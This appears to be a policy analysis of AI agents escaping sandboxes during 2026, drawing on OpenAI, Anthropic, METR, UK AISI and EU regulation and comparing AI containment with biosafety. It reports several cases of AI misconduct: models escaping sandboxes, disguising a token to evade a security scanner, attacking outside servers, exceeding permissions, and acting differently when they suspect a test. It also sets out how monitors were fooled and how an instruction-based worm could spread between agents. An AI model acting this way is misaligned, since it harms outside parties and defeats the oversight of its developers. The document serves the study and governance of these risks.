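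This was a sandbox escape in the strict sense. It did little obvious harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although the company quickly closed the entry, other contestants had already seen the new training method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest, so an internal model had passed OpenAI's research to a competitor's model without permission.

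In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner recognised a login token and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the token to evade the scanner. It told its user what it was doing and why, so a person or program reading its messages could have caught it.

OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking actions one at a time was not enough, because the model could combine many acceptable-looking steps into something nobody would have approved. The company built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. Anthropic had found a similar weakness in replays of Mythos 5, where a reminder about limits lost much of its effect within three turns.

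When the new monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can decide to continue. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but the user may not be the best judge of whether to continue, because someone waiting for a result has a reason to let the model carry on. In a similar case, the staff who received OpenAI's alert on 27 June let the ExploitGym run continue.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines and tried but failed to enter other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI's rating fits the results fairly well, but both cases could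 have ended worse.

| Subject | What OpenAI disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its purpose and its mathematical result | Its name and how many staff used it |
| The misbehaviour | Two detailed cases, plus three that the new safeguards missed | The total number of cases and how often they occurred |
| The pause | That it happened, and that limited use had resumed several weeks before the post | The dates and the length |
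| The new safeguards | How the monitor works in outline | The share of misbehaviour caught and the rate of false alarms |
| Outside checks | Nothing | Whether anyone outside the company reviewed the decision to resume |

The post is more candid than most company accounts of internal failures, and readers can check the details about the contest in public records. But OpenAI published it only after putting the model back in use, so outsiders could not question that decision beforehand.

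OpenAI also wrote in the post that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since internal use resumed. This statement applied to the restored internal access and gave no indication of what had gone wrong in OpenAI's tests. On the day the post appeared, the company was learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In August, it halted some internal activities with a new model over the model's potential for cyberattacks, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

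### Learning about faults through internal use

Drawing on the episode, OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, so a developer has to learn some of its behavior from real use. Limited internal use is a sensible place to start, because the company can watch closely, pause the model and turn each failure into a new test.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports this, because use by staff revealed behaviour that the company's first review had missed. If Anthropic had released the model to the public right after that review, customers would have found the problem instead.

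The argument holds only if the developer watches closely and can reverse what goes wrong. OpenAI could pause its model, but it could not take back a training method that other contestants had already learned. Models used internally also tend to have fewer restrictions and more valuable access than those offered to customers, so a fault can do more damage even though fewer people use the model.

Companies could follow METR's advice and still use models internally, as long as they test the models for dangerous abilities first and monitor them afterwards. OpenAI now recommends a similar approach. The harder disagreement is over whether a company should make these decisions alone, since outsiders bear some of the risk.

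### METR's assessment of four companies

METR examined that risk in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR published the results in May as its first *Frontier Risk Report*, which its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises.

METR assessed whether agents could start a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

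METR assessed the agents' abilities using benchmarks, information from the companies and open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. The agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, especially where success was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which a lasting rogue deployment would require.

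Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an extreme action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment and relied more on real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately.

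A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model to test the safeguards. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, quotes the researcher calling one weakness "a pretty severe vulnerability".

METR still thought that current models would find this very hard. The monitors did not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. The models METR studied would have to do that kind of planning in their chain of thought, because they could not solve hard problems without written reasoning. This is good evidence that monitoring can work, but only if companies read the reasoning and models continue to write it honestly.

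The July attack exposed another limit, because OpenAI had focused its monitoring of written reasoning elsewhere. METR concluded that agents could not survive an active investigation, but this is little reassurance if nobody starts one. METR had also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several parts of these assessments and has often accepted the conclusion that risk was low while finding the argument for it weak.

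The February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support that conclusion.

Anthropic's August report covers models up to 15 July, including its unreleased ones. The case it makes about misalignment has several parts:

- The models probably lack strong covert abilities, so they would struggle to do serious damage unnoticed.
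- The faults Anthropic knows about are unlikely to cause much harm.
- A severe hidden fault that affects everything a model does is very unlikely.
- Safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from known faults, or from hidden ones that appear only in some situations.

If each part of the case for low risk were well supported, a mistake in one would not be disastrous. In their October review, however, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. That makes their agreement fragile, because abilities are improving quickly and the case would have to rely more on its other parts as the models become more capable.

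Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. These criticisms are compatible with a low estimate of the risk.

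Their review was fairly light. Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since given some METR staff much wider access.

In November, METR reviewed a different part of the August report, using more private data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Such a threshold is useful only if the company recognises when a model reaches it.

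Readers cannot judge much of this for themselves. In the assessment of research speed that METR published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but the redactions meant that reviewers' better access gave the public little additional evidence.

### Legal duties before release

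California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly applies to internal use. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

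The public sees much less than the state does. The summaries are confidential, and a company must publish a report on a model only when it offers that model to others. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to defeat its controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's paused model injured nobody and told its user about the disguised token, so neither of the main cases in OpenAI's post clearly qualifies.

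No comparable federal law exists. Secure AI Now notes that nearly every AI bill in Congress at the time of METR's assessment focused on testing models before public release, which would not cover the period when only the developer uses them.

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for developers whose models pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack, according to Nemko Digital. The European Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control and cyber offence (Fortune, 2026). These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines only since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026).

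A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out one way to comply. Companies that follow it must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release, and guard against insider threats, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, a category that explicitly includes self-exfiltration.

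The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, so a model that a company uses only for its own research might fall outside the law, however capable it is. This exemption protects ordinary research from product regulation, but it also covers testing, which is when the 2026 incidents happened.

Whether the exemption applies is open to argument. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a stranger's server is acting in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and neither company planned such a trial. The exemption also fits the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a commercial product.

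### The European Commission's inquiries

Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU Commission Opens Formal AI Act Inquiry Into Anthropic's Unreleased Mythos Model* relays a report that Commission officials were discussing Claude Mythos's systemic risks with Anthropic before the model's launch. The headline is overstated, since the article describes discussions and the Commission did not yet have the power to open an enforcement case.

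After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission's AI Office some documents. The office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

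Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a dispute among lawyers over whether the Act's research exemption excludes models that escape from tests. The Commission may be able to avoid part of that dispute by examining how the companies assessed risk instead of treating the tests as violations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

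As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. Stanciuc reports that it was preparing to do so, possibly that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Officials also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales if it finds that the company broke the rules.

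## How an AI agent differs from a pathogen as a thing to contain

The Commission asks whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Biologists have asked the same question about microbes since Asilomar. Their answers apply to an AI agent only where it behaves like a microbe, and it behaves very differently in some of the ways that matter most for containment.

### Laboratory leaks, industrial accidents and genies

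After the attack on Hugging Face, several writers drew comparisons with biology. One newsletter titled its post *OpenAI's Lab Leak*. *From simulation to reality* (Duque, 2026) likens the attack to *Jurassic Park*, in which dinosaurs get around the biological safeguards the park's geneticist devised. METR had already made a more practical comparison in 2025, when it argued that AI developers need precautions as early as pathogen researchers do.

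Mogull (2026), chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, prefers to compare the AI incidents to industrial accidents in *Downwind of the Labs*. He points out that most industrial accidents stay inside the plant, and that the ones that make the news spread into the surrounding community. He thinks the AI incidents fit this pattern better than that of the usual cybersecurity disaster.

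The Brucella escape in Lanzhou, both a laboratory-style leak and an industrial accident, is probably the closest biological match for the July attack. The factory itself exposed nearly everyone who fell ill, so the harm depended on how long it kept releasing bacteria. OpenAI's agents likewise did their damage while running on OpenAI's computers. In Beijing, by contrast, closing the laboratory could not end the outbreak, because SARS was already passing between people. The public AI cases look more like Lanzhou than Beijing, although the phrase "lab leak" tends to bring Beijing to mind.

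Most published objections are to the phrase "going rogue" and apply only partly to the biological comparison. Schneier (2026), a security technologist, objects in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* that the phrase shifts responsibility away from whoever set the task, often the AI company itself. He prefers to compare the models to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher did not want. UK AISI published the exact prompt from its July test. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier concluded from that prompt that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. Moody (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues.

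The laboratory comparison holds up fairly well against these objections. Nobody blames a virus for leaving a laboratory, so the comparison keeps attention on the people who built and ran the barrier. It does leave out the problem Schneier identifies, because a pathogen has no instructions to misread. But his genie doesn't fit every case either, since OpenAI's agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then did it anyway, which is worse than using a loophole.

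### Searching for a way out

A pathogen escapes through gaps that people leave. The virus at Pirbright did not search the drains for a leak, and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk escaped because workers had removed a filter. Large populations of microbes do search in a limited sense, because random mutation can produce a drug-resistant strain. But mutation is not guided by information about the laboratory, such as who runs it.

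An AI agent can work out who is containing it. The AI Security Institute (2026) reported in April that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

A rare flaw in a barrier matters much more when the hazard can search for it. If a barrier has one gap among 1,000 possible places, a pathogen that drifts into one of those places at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. An AI agent that can check 500 different places before anyone stops it has a 50% chance.

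An AI agent can also become more hazardous during the work, whereas a biologist can usually rely on a risk grade given to an experiment earlier the same day. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI was mistaken to rely on an assessment of the model's intent from the start of the test. A long-running agent can acquire new capabilities as it works, and Alabi thinks each change should prompt a reassessment of which tools it may use and whether it should continue.

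An agent is easier to contain than a virus in one respect, because it needs a reason to leave and a virus does not. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis of three of the summer's incidents, concluded that the agents were trying to finish their tasks, or appear to finish them, and had no broader goal. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by removing the reason to leave, for example by not assigning impossible tasks.

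### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have known for half a century that programs are hard to confine. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program cannot pass that data to anyone else. He listed many ways the program could leak the data, including saving it to a file, sending it in a message, and hiding it in the bill for its services. He gave the name "covert channels" to routes that nobody designed for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

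Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program. He considered this impractical for most purposes, so he added a rule that anything a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined too.

OpenAI's package service failed this test because it was neither trustworthy nor confined. In a CNN report carried by KRDO, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew of the flaw the agents used.

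Lampson worried that a dishonest programmer might have built a leak into the program in advance. An AI agent can look for leaks while it runs, which makes confinement harder.

### Useful work needs openings

Biological laboratories also have openings, for staff, air, waste and samples, but virologists can get the knowledge they want while keeping the live virus inside. An AI agent, however, is often useful because it acts on systems beyond its own, by installing software or changing code that other people run.

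Even people testing AI agents have wanted openings in the containment, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July. The institute tightened its agents' internet access before resuming most of its evaluations in the autumn, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

AI agents keep getting more access in everyday work. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now does so routinely because this makes developers more productive. Anthropic splits the risk into how likely a failure is, which it says better training and safeguards have reduced, and how much damage a failure could do, which grows with ability and access. The overall risk can still rise even if failures become less likely. If failures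 became ten times rarer but each did twenty times the damage, the expected harm would double.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), with 420 signatories, recommends that organisations start by keeping models with strong hacking skills disconnected from the internet. For models that need a connection, it recommends weighing the actions they may take against people's limited ability to predict what they will do.

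AI developers can run many hacking tests on an isolated network, because the practice targets can sit on the same network. But an agent that repairs a company's live website has to be connected to it. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) describes security companies looking for controls that would still leave such agents useful. An AI developer can therefore run its tests in something like a BSL-4 laboratory, but most of its agents will work outside it.

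### Green's worm argument

Many pathogens spread by themselves once they escape a laboratory. No model is publicly known to have spread by copying its own weights, except in experiments with models that anyone could already download. But Green (2026) argues in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that instructions could spread between agents.

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, has in mind a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. A worm made of instructions would need a message that takes over an agent and an agent that will pass the message to another agent. OpenAI's agents showed something close to both. They worked in separate sandboxes but left instructions for one another in the package service, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. If the test runs were replaced by people's personal agents, and the package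 service by email, Slack and shared documents, the result would have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs", as Green puts it (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Such a worm would be a piece of text running on agents that other people had already installed and were paying for. It would not have to move any weights, so it would not be held back by the shortage of suitable hardware that makes self-exfiltration so difficult for a large model. Putting every agent in a separate sandbox would not stop it either, if the agents had to read one another's messages to do their jobs.

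OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, but Green knew of no case outside experiments when he wrote in September. The July agents are also weaker evidence than they first appear, because nearly all of them ran on one model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate, and they sought help with the same benchmark. A stranger's agent has a different owner and task, so a message would have to fool it. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 planted instructions meant for other people's coding assistants, but the institute found no resulting harm.

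Whether a worm grows depends on the same threshold as a disease outbreak: each case has to cause more than one new case on average. If a hijacked agent can reach 50 others, the worm grows when more than one in 50 of them, or 2%, obeys the message and passes it on. A defence that stopped 95% of attempts would sound strong, but it would still leave 2.5 new cases for every old one:

50 × 0.05 = 2.5

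Defenders would have an advantage that health officials lack, because many agents run on models from a few companies. Each company could add a filter that protected all its customers within hours. People running downloaded models would still have to protect themselves.

### What an escaped hazard needs, and who can stop it

A pathogen outside the laboratory needs a host, or somewhere to stay viable until it reaches one. An agent whose weights remain with its developer has less pressing needs, because the developer still supplies its computing power. Outside, it mostly looks for access. The July agents used a Modal customer's application, and Mythos 5 spent most of one run trying to open an account.

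Sometimes agents need only a place to write in order to communicate with each other. Willison describes another case, in which OpenAI agents doing research tasks exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks by editing public wikis. Outside researchers made the case public in September 2026. Moody counts it as a sandbox evasion, but by Willison's account the agents were supposed to have some web access. The Wikimedia Foundation then checked its own sites and found edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents too.

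These needs give outsiders a chance to interrupt an attack. A website can refuse an account or remove a malicious package, much as vaccination denies a virus its next host. But a public wiki is open to anyone by design, and its volunteers may not recognize an attack.

The biggest advantage in containing an agent rather than a virus is that the developer can switch off every copy at once, as long as the weights have not left the developer's systems. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and giving agents only short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

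An off switch helps only if someone knows to use it, and outsiders may learn of an attack too late to ask for a shutdown. Willison reports that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a repository of software packages, in May, and that independent researchers revealed the attack in September.

Switching agents off also leaves behind whatever they have made. At both OpenAI and UK AISI, later agents used what earlier ones had left. These leftovers are a little like bacterial spores, which stay dormant until conditions suit them. A developer that stops its agents therefore still has to remove what they left.

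### Why a barrier can fail for the next model

The smallpox virus in a freezer today is no better at getting through a filter than it was in 1978. A laboratory can therefore build a barrier for a known organism, test it and rely on it for years if somebody maintains it. But AI developers replace their models within months, and each new model may be better at finding flaws in the barrier.

An unchanged sandbox can hold one model and fail to contain its successor. The flaw that let OpenAI's long-running internal model post its contest entry was not new, as IST notes, but earlier models had given up at that point.

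UK AISI's results from December 2026 show how abrupt the change can be. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier simulations, the institute had planted a weak route for models to find, but this time it planted none, to test whether a model could find and exploit a route by itself (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

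| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, but they rule out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below about 78%:

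0.78^12 ≈ 0.05

The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the tests ran with cyber safeguards off and do not reflect how the models perform with them on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company's network.

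These conditions resemble those in sandboxes more than those in companies. Developers switch off the same safeguards in their own cyber evaluations, and IST found that none of the three incidents it analysed had real-time monitoring. Zero Energy tests whether a model can break into a network, whereas a sandbox has to stop a model from breaking out. But in both cases experts design a barrier and believe they have closed every practical route, and in Zero Energy a review by national specialists missed the routes that the models found.

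The virtual machine, a program that imitates a separate computer, is a common type of sandbox that already looks too weak for some AI agents. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays the results of a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber got out of virtual machines. The tester concluded that off-the-shelf virtual machines can no longer contain an agent with strong hacking skills, because such machines have too many features that could have a flaw.

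The AI Security Institute has found that letting agents use more computing power changes which tasks they can solve, so a sandbox that contained a model during a short test might fail to contain the same model during a long one.

Developers therefore need to test their barriers against each new model, but during the test the model is held by a barrier that has not yet been shown to contain it. Biologists can avoid this problem by testing a filter with harmless particles of the right size. Developers can use an older model as a harmless substitute, but this tests the barrier only against abilities the older model already has.

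### Training as biological containment

The scientists at Asilomar wanted to rely mainly on weakened organisms, with cabinets and air locks as extra protection. The nearest equivalent for AI is training a model to stop when it reaches a boundary. Like a bacterium's weakness, this training stays with the model when the outer barrier fails.

Anthropic's results from November 2026 suggest that such training can make a large difference. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

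Berg and colleagues accepted lighter precautions for weakened organisms only after rigorous tests. A model is much harder to test rigorously because, unlike a bacterium, it can suspect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

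An extreme example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the 96% also applied to Anthropic's tests, and that the model never crossed a boundary when it suspected an evaluation. All the crossings would then fall in the other 4% of scenarios, and the rate among those would be:

3.1 ÷ 4 ≈ 78%

The true rate is probably far from that, since the two percentages come from different tests and suspicion is unlikely to stop bad behaviour completely. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. Mythos 5 attacked real systems partly because it had decided that they were simulated. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks its conduct is being checked, but worse if it thinks its surroundings aren't real. The 3.1% could therefore be too low or too high.

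The host organisms discussed at Asilomar would be unable to live in nature, whereas a model trained to respect boundaries can still cross them, though it usually doesn't. This training is more like the safety training of laboratory staff, who could carry a culture out of the building but know that they must not.

Removing an ability from a model would be more like weakening an organism. Developers can attempt this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The AI Security Institute found that such filtering worked well on openly available models of proteins, but further training might undo it. Filtering would also be hard to apply to hacking, because a model that can find and fix security flaws already has most of the knowledge needed to exploit them.

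Newer models do not always behave better. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. For now, it makes sense to rely mainly on strong outer barriers and treat training as an extra margin of safety, the reverse of the order the Asilomar scientists chose. The Australian guidance likewise warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

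### Why the published rates are not escape rates

Anthropic found that six of 141,006 evaluation runs involved break-ins to outside systems, or about 4 in every 100,000. UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of incidents, but the second rate is roughly 1,900 times the first, mostly because the two organisations counted different things.

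| Figure | What it counts | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's search | 6 runs that broke into outside systems | 141,006 evaluation runs of many kinds | About 4 in 100,000 |
| UK AISI's test | 10 runs with unsanctioned actions, including failed attempts | 122 runs with deliberate internet access | About 8% |
| American laboratories | 4 infections at BSL-3 | 2,044 laboratory-years | About 0.2% a year |

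Anthropic's count includes a run only if somebody left a connection open and the model then used it to attack an outsider. The overall rate is therefore the chance of an open connection multiplied by the chance that a model with one attacks an outsider. The six runs counted would put that second chance at 0.6% if 1,000 runs had an open connection, and at 6% if only 100 did. Both are consistent with the count, so the total mostly reflects how rarely a connection was open.

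In UK AISI's test the connection was always open, so the 8% reflects how the models behaved when they had one. That figure is an average across seven models. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took all the unsanctioned actions, while the other five took none in a total of 44 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for those five could still be as high as about 7%. UK AISI also counted failed attempts, whereas all six of Anthropic's runs gained access to someone's systems.

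There was no barrier between the agents and the internet in either AI case, so neither figure measures how often a working barrier fails. The laboratory figure comes much closer, since the laboratories were always trying to keep live pathogens away from their staff. It is also given in infections per year of work, while an agent's run can last minutes or days.

The closest thing to an escape rate for AI comes from Mythos Preview's training, where the model got past its network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes. But the figure applies to one model in one sandbox, and the successes all relied on the same weakness. Anthropic could have cut the rate sharply by fixing that weakness, but a more capable model might have raised it again by finding another.

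## Biosafety practices that AI developers have adopted or lack

For decades, biologists have used committees, permits and inspectors to decide which barriers an experiment needs and to check that those barriers still work. AI developers have adopted parts of this system, many of them since July 2026, but few of those parts are compulsory.

### Graded levels of precaution

Before they start work, laboratory staff use biosafety levels to determine which precautions to take. The level depends on the procedure as well as the organism. The system fails when people are wrong about what they are handling, as CDC staff were in 2014 when they sent out live anthrax they thought was dead.

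In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving weapons advice too unreliable to be useful. A model reached ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks do, or could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 and above until models came closer to those levels.

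Each level specified the safeguards required for models with certain abilities. Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities during training. If the model reached the next level, the company had to have that level's safeguards ready or pause until it did.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In October 2024 it began using the levels to grade safeguards instead of models, and set separate thresholds for the abilities that would trigger each grade. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security requirement to leave out sophisticated insiders. The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. It argued that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks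 the whole industry should do, and relies more on regular risk reports.

These revisions made the scheme less like a biosafety level, which a laboratory must meet before starting work. A laboratory that lacks the required air handling can't waive that requirement on the grounds that a competitor opened without it. In a risk report, the developer argues that the risk is acceptable, and METR found the argument in Anthropic's February report inadequate.

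Anthropic's levels also depended mainly on what a model can do, not on what staff are doing with it, even though the same model is more dangerous in a hacking test with its safeguards off than when it answers customers' questions. OpenAI's new rules are closer to the biological approach on this point. In its August technical report, OpenAI set basic protections for all its research computing and stricter ones for high-risk work.

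OpenAI also grades its models, under its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, after determining that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. The scientists at Asilomar expected to revise their own rules as evidence came in, so a revision is not a bad sign in itself. But both companies decide when to change the standards they have to meet.

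### Approval before dangerous work

American institutions that receive federal money for recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee review it, with at least five members, including two from outside the institution. This system has had failures too. The Sunshine Project, a campaign group whose records requests uncovered many accidents, reported in 2004 that some committees rarely or never met. Local reviewers also approved the experiments that made H5N1 spread between ferrets, and public debate over whether anyone should do such work began only after the researchers had finished.

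OpenAI's closest equivalent to a biosafety committee is its Safety Advisory Group, which assesses models and safeguards and advises the company's leaders. Its members are OpenAI's own safety leaders, so it lacks the outside members that such a committee must have. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety at a higher level.

After the July incidents, Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI paused some of their work and changed the conditions for restarting it. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. UK AISI had routinely allowed internet access in this kind of test and now requires staff to justify it.

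| | Anthropic | OpenAI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Stronger sandboxes for high-risk hacking tests | Two independent layers for high-risk work | Finer controls on what agents can reach |
| Internet access | Off by default in hacking tests | None for high-risk work, apart from a service that supplies stored web content; case by case for other research | Staff must justify it |
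| Live monitoring | A classifier blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person | Monitors read the chain of thought in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools | Monitors can flag or block actions outside the test's scope |
| Impossible tasks | Testers must confirm that a task can be solved | Training rewards models for stopping safely | Staff check that the intended route works |

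By 1 October the AI Security Institute had made its promised changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and was able to resume most of its evaluations.

OpenAI also changed how it handles alerts. For the most severe ones, it aims to notify responders within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a problem, and now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A dangerous run should therefore last about an hour at most after the monitor flags it. This is an improvement on 27 June, when responders let the run continue, but it still depends on people following the rule. OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

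In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had also built offline environments for training and testing and used its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Finding these gaps in a deliberate search is much better than finding them during an ordinary test, but the results also suggest that the first version of a stronger barrier will still have gaps.

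Approval is harder to organise in AI than in biology because there is much more to approve. Anthropic trains its models on a large number of automated tasks, and by spring 2026 it was producing them faster than its reviewers could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and required staff to recertify every repaired task before using it again. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks because they were broken, rewarded cheating or had other problems. Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which let flawed tasks stay in training.

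These checks matter for containment because training on flawed tasks can make a model misbehave. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to get a better score. None of the company's public models misbehaved as badly. A biosafety committee reviews perhaps a few dozen projects at a meeting, so its methods would need extensive automation to check training tasks.

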